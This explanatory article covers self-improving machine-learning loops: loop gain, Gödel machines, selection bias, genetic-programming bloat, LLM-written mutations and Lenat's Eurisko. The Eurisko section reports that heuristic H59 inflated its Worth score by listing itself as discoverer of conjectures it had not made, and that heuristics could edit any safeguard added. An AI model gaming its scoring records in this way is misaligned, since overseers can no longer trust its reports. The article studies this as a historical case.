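# Automated machine learning that improves itself: what forty years of systems show about stability and oversight

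## Self-improvement loops in machine learning: the parts and the terms

Automated machine learning uses programs to make design choices that people otherwise make by hand when they build a learning system. A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the output fits the data. Before training starts, someone has to choose how many layers the network has and how they connect (its architecture), which quantity training should reduce (the loss), which rule turns an error into an adjustment (the optimizer), and how large each adjustment may be (the learning rate). Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, notes that people still do most of this work, that it takes much manual effort, and that it is limited by human creativity and knowledge. Since the 1980s, researchers have used search programs to make some of these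 choices.

Some automated machine learning systems use the output of one round of search to help carry out the next, an arrangement called a self-improvement loop. Unlike a one-off search, a loop raises the question of whether the gains build on one another, level off, or give way to errors that carry over into later rounds.

### The four parts of a loop

In every such loop, a program proposes candidates, scores them, selects among them and uses those it selected to start the next round. In a search for a better image classifier, for example, the program might propose a thousand architectures, then score each one by training it briefly and counting its correct answers on pictures not used in training. It keeps the best ten and alters them to make the next thousand. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) divides a round similarly, into generating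 candidates, selecting one and committing the change. In its formula, an accepted change is one that scored well, which may or may not be an improvement.

The scoring step usually contains a whole training run, so one process sits inside another. The inner loop trains or runs one candidate, and the outer loop uses the results to change the candidate or the training rule. For architectures, *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) gives the nesting as two minimizations:

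find the architecture A that minimizes L_val(A, w*), where w* are the weights that minimize L_train(A, w).

Here L_train is the error on the training data and L_val is the error on a separate validation set. Each step of the outer loop requires a complete run of the inner loop, so testing a thousand candidates takes a thousand training runs.

Hardly anyone has the computing budget for that, so most searches use a proxy, a score that is quick to compute and stands in for what people want. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, covers these shortcuts under performance estimation, which means quickly predicting how well an architecture will do without training it fully. A common proxy is accuracy after a short training run. A proxy's scores can be far from the true values and still be useful, as long as they rank the candidates in roughly the right order. But a search also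 finds the candidates that the proxy ranks too high, since those score well too.

In most systems, people fix nearly everything except the candidates. They choose the search space, which is the set of candidates the search can express; a search over arrangements of known layer types will never return a new type of layer. They also choose the proxy, the selection rule, the number of rounds, and whether a result goes back into the loop or out to a user. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that if the learning rule is automated, someone has to design the process that searches for learning rules. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, makes a related point about the score, which is that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. It finds that in nearly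 all of this work the signal is automatic, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use.

People also choose the tasks used for scoring, which is why transfer matters. A search result transfers if it still helps on tasks, model sizes or run lengths outside the search. Learning algorithms that people wrote tend to work across a wide range of datasets. Kirsch observes that most automatically found ones learn very quickly on tasks like those used to find them but generalize poorly to others.

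### Three degrees of self-reference

Self-improvement loops differ in what their results can change. In the mildest case, a fixed searcher improves an artefact that plays no part in later searches, as when an architecture search returns a better image classifier. In other loops, the artefact speeds up later searches. For example, a learned optimizer, a small network that replaces the hand-written rule for updating weights, can train the next learned optimizer. In some systems, the searcher edits itself. In meta-genetic programming, the operations that alter programs are themselves programs that can be altered. Only a searcher that edits itself is strictly self-referential, because it changes its own procedure for making changes.

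A fixed searcher starts its second run exactly as capable as it was at the start of the first. A learned optimizer, when reused, may shorten every round without expanding what the search can find. A self-editing searcher might shorten the rounds and expand what the search can find, but it might also break the tool it would need to repair the mistake.

Which systems count as self-improving is open to dispute. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is whether a change that a system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The survey classes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that generates programs, tests them and keeps the best, as a precursor because its rules for proposing and judging programs stay largely fixed. Chen and colleagues cite the same system for discovering algorithms that feed back into the infrastructure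 of AI development. Both descriptions fit, because the algorithms AlphaEvolve finds make later work more efficient without changing how it searches. Niu and colleagues remark that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, may still depend on a fixed procedure for generating and evaluating the rewrites.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber built a network that rewrites all of its own weights, with no outside training rule. People fixed only the network's layout, the score, and a rule that gave better-scoring versions more running time. For comparison, the researchers kept this selection rule but made the changes to the network random. Self-modification did no better than random change at choosing between two levers, only one of which gave a reward, but it improved faster at balancing a pole. The pole result suggests that selection had favoured good ways of changing as well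 as good behaviour. The experiments are tiny (five repeats, and a pole that stays up for about 100 steps), and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the running-time rule is itself an optimizer.

### Loop gain

Whether a loop runs away or peters out depends on a single ratio. Loop gain, r, is the size of one round's improvement divided by that of the round before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some score and r stays constant. Then for r below 1 the total comes to

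10 + 10r + 10r² + … = 10 / (1 − r).

At r = 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, so the loop improves in every round but its total gain never exceeds 20 points, twice the first gain. At r = 0.9, the limit is 100 points. At r = 1, every round adds another 10 points and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

When r is close to 1, small differences in it can greatly change the total gain over many rounds, but short experiments cannot detect them. Three rounds add 27.1 points at r = 0.9 and 30 at r = 1, yet with more rounds the total approaches 100 points in the first case and grows without limit in the second. In practice, r also changes from round to round. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and early rounds tend to collect the easy gains, so a loop that starts with r above 1 may soon drop well below it. The ratio also leaves out the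 amount of computing used. If each round takes twice the computing of the last, a steady gain of 10 points per round means that the return on computing halves every round.

### Schmidhuber's thesis and the Gödel machine

All of this assumes that the gains are real. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on search programs that edit themselves since he was a student, gave the most demanding answer to that worry. Schmidhuber (1987), *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, a 62-page diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, started from genetic programming, which evolves programs by varying them and keeping the fitter ones. Schmidhuber (2020), *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, recalls that the thesis applied genetic programming to itself, so that a level above the ordinary programs evolved better methods of genetic programming, with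 further levels above it. The thesis also described a simple language that could extend itself. Its experiments produced no concrete case of self-reference, and Schmidhuber thought the computers of the day were too weak to make one likely.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber turned to systems that judged their own changes by evidence. Such a system tracked its reward over its whole life and undid any self-modification that was not followed by a higher rate of reward. This worked in experiments, but it could not guarantee that a change was the best available. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed judging changes by proof instead.

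A Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the environment, perhaps not very well. The other searches for proofs. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code, whatever its builders know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher produces pairs, each made of a piece of replacement code and a proof, until it has proved a statement of this form:

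utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on.

At that point the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite any of its software, the proof searcher included.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of keeping the present code. Keeping it means continuing to search, so this utility already takes into account every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof that switching has higher utility therefore also proves that the machine should not wait for a later rewrite. In this sense Schmidhuber shows the change to be globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The same condition protects the machine's goal, because the machine may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is better according to the old one. A bogus function that promises easy reward fails that test.

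A Gödel machine must ignore even real improvements if it cannot prove them. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a physical machine also has limited time and memory. For learning systems, the obstacle is more practical. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that it is hard to get an adequate model, and then a proof, for a change to a complex system that people know only through noisy observations. *Gödel Machines* dates from 2003. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) found no implementation a decade later, and Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, give the machine as their example of a vision that remains theoretical. Practical systems relax the proof requirement and accept a change because it scored well.

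### Selection bias and the held-out test

Scores are noisy. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting weights gives different results. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts this fluctuation among the drawbacks of judging an architecture by training it. When a search keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, it favors lucky ones as well as good ones. The top score therefore tends to be partly due to luck, which is called selection bias.

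To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates whose true quality varies around the average with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 points. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 3.24 × 0.5 = 1.62 points better than the average candidate. True quality accounts for 0.3²/0.5², or 36 per cent, of the variance in the scores, and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real, so 0.58 points of the lead come from true quality and the other 1.04 from luck.

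Adding candidates increases both the winner's true gain and the amount by which its score overstates that gain. The best of 10,000 appears to be 1.93 points above the mean but is truly 0.69 above. Measuring fewer candidates repeatedly is more efficient. Scoring 250 candidates four times each takes as many evaluations as scoring 1,000 once, and the winner by average score is truly about 0.70 points above the mean. This matches the winner among 10,000 with a tenth of the evaluations.

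In a loop, the error recurs every round. If no candidate is better than the current system and the noise is 0.4, the best of 1,000 candidates will still appear about 1.30 points ahead each time. Anyone who adds up the winning margins will record steady progress, with a loop gain of exactly 1, even though the system isn't improving.

The remedy is for researchers to score only the winner on held-out data or tasks, meaning ones that played no part in the search. Because the search did not use these scores to choose the winner, luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it, and the expected lead is the true 0.58. Wu and colleagues ran a short loop of this kind, in which a program proposed new learning rates for an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development data used to choose it and 11.9 on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images, so the loop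 adopted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development data but lost 0.02 on fresh draws, so the loop kept the old version.

A held-out test becomes less reliable as it is reused. If researchers adjust the search because of a held-out score, or compare several winners on the test and keep the best, the test becomes another selection step. If twenty equally good finalists are compared once with noise of 0.4 points, the winner will appear about 0.75 points better than the average finalist. When the noise comes from the particular examples in the test, testing on new examples helps, but retraining the finalists does not, because the old examples would favour the same finalist again.

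The alternative, used by Wu and colleagues, is to keep the evaluator and the confirmation data out of the system's reach and fix in advance the total chance, say 5 per cent, of ever accepting a change that is no improvement. They ration this total across successive tests. One of their schedules gives the k-th test 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each on a small numerical problem, quick screening alone let through at least one non-improving change in 76.5 per cent of runs, while the rationed test let through none. The rationed test needed about nine times as many evaluations, and its final success rate was 77.7 per cent, against 75.8 per cent for screening alone. With a stricter error tolerance, screening alone made no mistakes and the extra evaluations brought no benefit. A plain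 5 per cent test at every step, without rationing, did as well in both settings with fewer evaluations.

Rationing also causes some real improvements to fail the test. In a simulated case, Wu and colleagues calculate that a real gain of fixed size passes 28.7 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, but 4.6 per cent of the time at the level left for the tenth test, with the same limit on data. The bookkeeping is even harder for a searcher that edits itself, because it can enlarge its own search space as it goes. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a gain on validation data is enough for such a system only if the set of candidates it can reach stays bounded relative to the data available.

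## Genetic programming: why evolved programs grow without getting better

Genetic programming, the method that Schmidhuber's thesis applied to itself, builds each new generation of programs from parts of those that scored best. The search space is unbounded unless people limit program length. In practice, evolved programs grow, sometimes by a factor of many thousands, and they keep growing after their scores stop improving. This growth without a matching gain in performance is called bloat. In a self-improvement loop that produces code, bloat means each round takes more computation while improvements become rarer.

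### From two parents to a child

In the standard form, which John Koza laid out in a 1992 book, a program is a tree. The leaves are inputs and constants, every other node is a function such as addition, and the root node at the top gives the program's output. The formula x² + 2 is a tree of five nodes. The root is a plus sign, and beneath it are the constant 2 and a multiplication sign with two leaves, both x.

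A run starts with a population of random trees. The system runs every tree on a set of test cases and gives it a fitness, based for example on its average error. It chooses each parent by tournament selection, typically drawing seven trees at random and taking the fittest. Subtree crossover then replaces a random branch in a copy of one parent with a copy of a random branch from another. Some systems also use mutation, which replaces a branch with newly generated random code. The children replace their parents, and the cycle starts again.

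Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, tested at x = 0, 1 and 2. Crossover replaces the leaf 2 in the first parent with the branch x + 1 from the second.

| Program | Nodes | Output at x = 0, 1, 2 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | 1, 3, 7 | – |
| First parent: x·x + 2 | 5 | 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 |
| Second parent: 3·(x + 1) | 5 | 3, 6, 9 | 2.33 |
| Child: x·x + (x + 1) | 7 | 1, 3, 7 | 0 |

This child matches the target exactly. If crossover had instead removed the branch x·x and inserted the leaf 3, the child would have been 3 + 2, with a mean error of 2.67. Several studies cited in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), including Soule and Heckendorn's from 2002, found that crossover and mutation lower fitness more often than they raise it, and that many changes have no effect on fitness.

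The child has two more nodes than its first parent because a branch of three nodes replaced a single leaf. The opposite swap is just as likely, so crossover alone leaves the average size of a population unchanged, and growth must have another cause.

### The ant and the square law

*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) traced the growth to selection by fitness by comparing runs in which fitness decided which programs bred with runs in which it did not. The runs used the Santa Fe trail, a standard problem in which a program steers an artificial ant along a broken line of 89 food pellets on a grid. Fitness is the number of pellets the ant eats in a fixed number of steps. Walter Tackett had similarly found in 1994 that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that programs did not bloat when selection ignored fitness completely.

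In 2000, Langdon predicted how fast programs would grow in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*. In earlier runs, trees had deepened at a roughly constant rate of about one level per generation. Their shape had also come to resemble that of random trees, whose average depth is close to 2√(πn) for a tree with n function nodes. This means n ≈ depth²/(4π), so a tree 100 levels deep has about 800 function nodes and a tree 200 levels deep has about 3,200. If depth rises in proportion to the number of generations, size should rise with the square of the number of generations. He predicted slower growth for trees of fewer than about a thousand nodes.

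Langdon tested the prediction on two small problems, running each ten times. The first was to find a formula that reproduces x⁴ − x² at ten points, with a population of 50. The second was the 6-multiplexor, a logic problem in which two of six inputs form an address and the program must output whichever of the other four inputs the address picks out. Fitness was the number of correct answers over all 64 input combinations, and the population was 500. He removed the usual size limits and let the runs continue until generation 600 or until a program reached a million nodes.

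On the formula problem, nine of the ten populations bloated. In the tenth, copies of a three-node program took over permanently. From generation 12 to 400, average program size in the other nine grew as the number of generations to the power 1.9, close to the predicted 2. At that rate, doubling the number of generations multiplies size by 3.7. Multiplexor programs grew with a power of only 1.5, so doubling the number of generations multiplied their size by 2.8. On both problems, most new generations contained no program better than the best so far.

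Langdon attributes the slower growth to crossover losing its effect. In very large multiplexor programs, of up to a million nodes, swapping a branch hardly ever changed the output. In some generations every program had the same fitness, even though nearly all of them had different code. A tournament among seven equally fit programs picks a parent at random, and the share of such tournaments rose towards 100 per cent in all ten runs. With so few differences in fitness left, selection drove growth only weakly. Errors on the formula problem vary continuously, so exact ties are less common there, and growth did not slow in the same way.

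Running a program takes time in proportion to its length, so total computing time grows faster than program size. Langdon estimated that it grows as the number of generations raised to a power between 2.2 and 3. A run with ten times as many generations would therefore take between about 160 and 1,000 times as long, mostly to evaluate programs no better than those it already had.

### Why longer programs survive

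Programs grow even though length itself does not make them fitter. The oldest explanation, which Tackett credited to Andrew Singleton, is that surplus code protects working code from crossover. For example, adding (x − x)·T to the seven-node program x·x + (x + 1), where T is any branch of 89 nodes, gives a tree of 101 nodes. Since x − x is zero, nothing in T can affect the output, and a crossover point chosen at random falls inside T 88 per cent of the time. Most children of the long program therefore work exactly as well as their parent, whereas nearly every cut in the short program changes what it computes. Once improvements are rare, programs spread by having children no worse than themselves, which favours programs with surplus code.

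Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, found such protection on a large scale. In one multiplexor run, a program of 15,495 nodes at generation 400 contained only 111 that affected its output. Much of the rest lay beneath nodes that returned the same value whatever the input. At generation 312, every program in this population had the same fitness for the first time, and over the next 500 generations 99.6 per cent of children differed from their parents only in code beneath such a node. Few children lost fitness, and for 90 per cent of those that did, the parent that supplied the root was smaller than average.

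Surplus code protects working code only if crossover makes a single cut per child. Riccardo Poli pointed out that if each node mutates at a fixed rate, the chance of changing working code depends only on how much of it there is, so surplus code doesn't protect it.

Terence Soule proposed a second explanation, called removal bias. Surplus code sits at the outer ends of the tree, so removing a small branch is often harmless, while removing a large one is more likely to take out working code. The branch that replaces it can be any size if it lands in surplus code. Harmless swaps therefore tend to add more code than they remove, and the children that survive selection are on average larger than their parents.

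The third explanation, which does not depend on damage, is that there are far more long programs than short ones. Trees with three two-input functions come in 5 shapes and trees with ten come in 16,796, even before counting the choices of functions and inputs. Above a certain size, the share of programs at each level of fitness hardly changes with length, so the number at each level grows about as fast as the total. A search that cannot find better programs and discards worse ones will drift among equally good programs, most of which are long. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested the protection explanation, judged it incomplete, and attributed bloat mainly to the greater number of long programs. If they are right, any search over programs of variable length will bloat unless something in it favours short ones. They also built new operators that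 caused much less bloat.

Soule later published contrary evidence. Soule and Heckendorn (2002) added mutations that changed single nodes and found that programs grew more, as the protection explanation predicts, since more frequent damage makes protection more valuable. They also found that the larger the branch that crossover removed, the worse the child program tended to perform, while the size of the inserted branch mattered much less. That difference supports removal bias, and Soule and Heckendorn took it as evidence against drift, which gives no reason to expect such a difference.

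The explanations are compatible, as Langdon noted in 2000. Protection and removal bias describe how longer programs outcompete shorter ones, but neither determines how fast programs will grow, and reasoning from protection had led to false predictions of exponential growth. The explanation based on the number of long programs predicts a growth rate and a shape, and both predictions were roughly right on the formula problem.

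### Hundreds of millions of nodes

If failed children drive the growth, it should end once programs are so large that crossover almost never hits working code. In 2017 Langdon estimated this size as roughly the population size times the size of the working code. For 500 programs with about 497 working nodes each, that is 248,500 nodes. A random cut in a tree of that size has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting working code, so about one child per generation is damaged. Even one damaged child matters, because it appears in about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments needed to produce 500 children.

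He checked the estimate with ten runs of 50 programs each, lasting up to 100,000 generations without a size limit. The estimate for these runs was about 25,000 nodes, and the median of the average program size was 42,507. The estimate therefore gives the right order of magnitude for the average, but sizes varied widely and could go far above it. The largest trees reached between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes before the populations shrank, and by the end the average program was at most 6 per cent of the size of the largest.

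On a continuous problem, growth may have no such limit. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved formulas to match x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. With 4,000 programs, all ten runs hit a size limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000. Each run improved on its best fitness between 389 and 3,583 times, usually by very small steps. One run with 500 programs lasted 111,582 generations, produced a tree of almost 400 million nodes, and made its last improvement only 2,819 generations before the end. So these programs did get better, but they grew to millions of nodes, while a person given the constant 1 can write the exact formula with 15.

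Adding test cases does little to make crossover effective again in such large trees. *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust* (Langdon, 2022) made small changes in random polynomials of 12,500 and 750,000 additions and multiplications and followed the effects up the tree. Computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so a small difference deep in the tree often disappears before it reaches the root. Even with 1,501 test cases, deep changes seldom affected fitness, which means crossover can hardly damage or improve such a tree. *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second* (Langdon, 2022) used this to save time by stopping the recalculation once a change had disappeared. Langdon also suggested that this loss of small differences may be why evolution stagnates, and that programs may need to avoid deep nesting.

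### Limits, penalties and trade-offs

The simplest way to limit growth is to forbid programs above a certain size or depth. Langdon compared an unrestricted run on a formula of degree five with runs under two common limits, 17 levels of depth and 200 nodes. Trees started at an average depth of 3.64 and gained 1.2 levels per generation, so they should have reached the depth limit after about 11 generations. Both restricted populations began to differ from the unrestricted one at about generation 12. Limits that seem generous at the start can therefore affect most of a run.

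Limits on tree size or depth can also do harm. When most trees are close to the limit, crossover succeeds only if the incoming branch fits in the space available. This restricts which parts of a program can still change, and earlier experiments that Langdon cites showed that the restriction can make a population settle too soon on a poor solution. On some problems a limit helps by accident. A depth limit produces bushier trees, and bushy trees are more likely than random ones to solve parity problems, which ask whether the number of ones in the input is even.

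Parsimony pressure makes size count against a program without forbidding it. Selection uses an adjusted fitness:

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size

Suppose one multiplexor program gets 60 of the 64 cases right with 50 nodes, and another gets 62 right with 450 nodes. With c = 0.01, the adjusted scores are 59.5 and 57.5, so the shorter program scores higher. With c = 0.001, they are 59.95 and 61.55, so the longer one does. The scores are equal at c = 0.005, where the penalty for 400 extra nodes cancels the two extra correct answers. A much larger penalty ruins the search. A one-leaf program that always outputs the same data input gets 40 cases right, and it outscores the 50-node program once c exceeds about 0.41.

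Nobody knows the right penalty per node, c, in advance, and it may change during a run. One solution is to recalculate c every generation as the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size, which cancels any tendency for larger programs to score higher. For example, if three programs of 10, 20 and 30 nodes have fitness 40, 50 and 48, then c is 0.4 and the adjusted scores are 36, 42 and 36. If each program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its adjusted score, the average parent has 20 nodes, the same as the current population average. Without the penalty, the average parent would have 20.6 nodes, and the excess would build up over generations.

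Multi-objective selection avoids having to set a penalty for size. It keeps a program unless another is better on either fitness or size and at least as good on the other, so both multiplexor programs in the example would survive. The single leaf would also survive, because nothing is shorter, and useless small programs can fill up the population. A milder version uses size only to break ties in fitness. This works well on the multiplexor, which has just 65 possible scores, but ties are rare when fitness is a continuous error.

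### When a language model writes the mutations

In many recent systems, a language model writes the changes. Programs can still grow in these systems, even though the model may shorten them and there is no reason to expect the same growth as under random crossover. *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) followed programs from LLaMEA, a framework in which a language model writes and revises optimization algorithms, and found that their length rose consistently over the search, especially when the model was GPT-4o.

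The instructions to the model make a large difference. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025) compared six versions of LLaMEA, with five runs of each. The best version alternated between asking the model to simplify the current algorithm and asking it to write a new one, and it kept improving without bloat. Several others became more complex without a proportional gain. The best version also had other features, such as keeping only one program at a time, so the comparison does not prove that the request to simplify caused its success.

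*LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect. It uses a language model to evolve the selection rule of a genetic programming system that fits formulas to data, and compares runs with and without bloat control. Without bloat control, the code grew excessively long, most of all when the model received no expert knowledge about the problem. With it, the rules stayed at about 50 lines, their scores improved faster, and the code cost less to generate.

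Growth is less dramatic across a wider range of systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers 121 runs of four frameworks on 16 tasks. On mathematics tasks, the best program in the median run was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. On programming-contest tasks, which began with long programs, length hardly changed. However, each run had only 100 steps and produced fewer programs than one generation of Langdon's multiplexor population. The final program on the mathematics tasks was typically six edits away from the original, which implies growth of about 5 per cent per edit. At that rate, a few dozen successive edits would make a program several times as long.

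About 30 per cent of the lines that the models added in these runs were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, found a related pattern without selection. They had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. If programs that differ only in individual actions and conditions count as one structure, the median chain passed through about 10 structures, compared with about 143 for random subtree mutation with depth capped at four levels. The number depended heavily on the prompt's wording. One model averaged 140 structures per chain when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation".

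The drift explanation of bloat assumes a search that favors no program over another that is equally good. Language models strongly favor some programs over others, which may keep programs short in one system and lengthen them in another. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, has an archive that sorts programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs. A new program can replace only the program in its own cell, and only if it scores higher. Whether the model favors long or short programs, a long program therefore cannot push a much shorter one out of the archive, however well it scores.

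## Eurisko and meta-genetic programming: search rules that change themselves

Genetic programming normally uses the same crossover throughout a run, even after the program trees have grown so large that crossover hardly affects them. Two early projects let a search change its own rules as it ran. In 1976, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began work on Eurisko, a program whose rules of thumb could rewrite one another. In 1998, Bruce Edmonds of Manchester Metropolitan University described meta-genetic programming, in which the operations that alter programs evolve alongside the programs. Both men found it hard to score a rule that makes changes, because much of its value depends on what happens several rounds later.

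### Rules that a program can edit

Eurisko grew out of AM, or Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and combined and altered them using heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to try a more general version of a concept that had few examples. AM reached arithmetic, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, reports that the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit numbers, and that the program needed a way to find new heuristics.

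Eurisko stores heuristics in the same form as every other concept: an entry with named slots that the program can read and change. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains that each entry has a number called Worth, between 0 and 1,000. In a war game, for example, the Worth of an energy gun began at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that enough armour made ships immune to it. A second number records how useful the entry has been to Eurisko's own work. For the energy gun, this number fell from 500 to 400 because attempts to draw analogies with other weapons had produced little.

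The program works through lists of tasks in order of priority, and a task can be to improve a heuristic. In Lenat's main example, one heuristic recommended generalizing any operation that had often succeeded. This applied to H12, a much-used heuristic, so Eurisko added the task of generalizing H12 to a list. Another heuristic carried out the task by replacing AND with OR in the quick test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was relevant no more often than before, and Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in any heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most were too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of one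 other.

Learning of this kind is slow. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts along the way. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

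Lenat also stored the main control loop as editable entries, hoping that Eurisko would improve it. He reports that Eurisko's changes to this code always caused bugs.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko became famous for winning a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet, and the rules filled more than a hundred pages. A fleet could contain up to 100 ships, each with about 50 adjustable parameters. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko altered the fleet, at first randomly, and simulated battles between versions. It then turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules that guided later changes.

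The fleet that won in July 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most opponents had about twenty ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the opponent's. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships without armour.

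These designs exploited oddities in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, which made the first such hit harmless. Lenat acknowledges that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real naval design, but the simulation was still a good measure of what he wanted because the tournament used the same rules.

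Lenat did much of the selection himself. By August 1982, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. After every 12 hours or so, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate he intervened about a hundred times. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for winning and Eurisko 40 per cent, adding that neither could have won alone. This split is his own judgement, and he describes no run without his pruning. Another player, the 1981 runner-up, had a similar but less extreme fleet.

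Some well-known parts of the story come from later accounts. Johnson reports 10,000 simulated battles, which is plausible because 1,300 hours would allow about 8 minutes per battle, and Lenat says each took between 2 and 30 minutes. Lenat also told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so before the tournament, and that after his second win they threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again. In his own paper, which the journal received in August 1982, Lenat mentions neither point and looks forward to the 1983 contest.

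Lenat may have known about some of the changes much earlier. His computer files included a draft of changes to the tournament rules, Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), dated 4 February, five months before the tournament. In it, Housman discusses the success of missiles and complains about games that ran for more than 400 turns. The final rules could still have come late, as Lenat recalled. But Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, don't distinguish the draft from the final rules and say the organizers changed the rules a week before the event.

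For decades, outsiders could not examine the program because Lenat kept the code to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023, after Lenat's death. The online repository *EURISKO*, by seveno4, provides a copy that runs on a current version of Interlisp, the language Lenat used. The code alone would not reproduce the winning fleets, since Lenat's edits between runs were part of the search.

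### A heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it and at first could not see why it was so valuable. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had made none of the discoveries.

Eurisko recorded which heuristic had discovered what in ordinary slots that any heuristic could edit. A heuristic could therefore raise its Worth score by changing the record instead of finding anything. The inflated score also affected later work, since Eurisko preferred heuristics with higher Worth when other considerations were equal. Unlike a Gödel machine, Eurisko required no proof that a new rule helped, so it depended on Worth scores to remove bad rules.

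Lenat found this kind of error hard to prevent because heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify, which allowed Eurisko to keep changing its search rules.

In Johnson's version, the heuristic found the existing concepts with the highest Worth and entered itself as their creator. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that some heuristics resembled viruses. Lenat's paper identifies only H59 as taking credit this way, though it treats this as a general type of error. It also describes a heuristic that recommended deleting all machine-written heuristics. Eurisko happened to delete that heuristic early on, which ended the problem. Johnson adds that some heuristics did little except trigger themselves, which created endless loops.

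### Why Eurisko made slow progress

Lenat attributed the slow progress mainly to the way he had written the heuristics. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. Small changes to these programs often produced another meaningful concept. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded because Lisp suits mathematics well. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also found that discovering new heuristics was much more difficult than expected.

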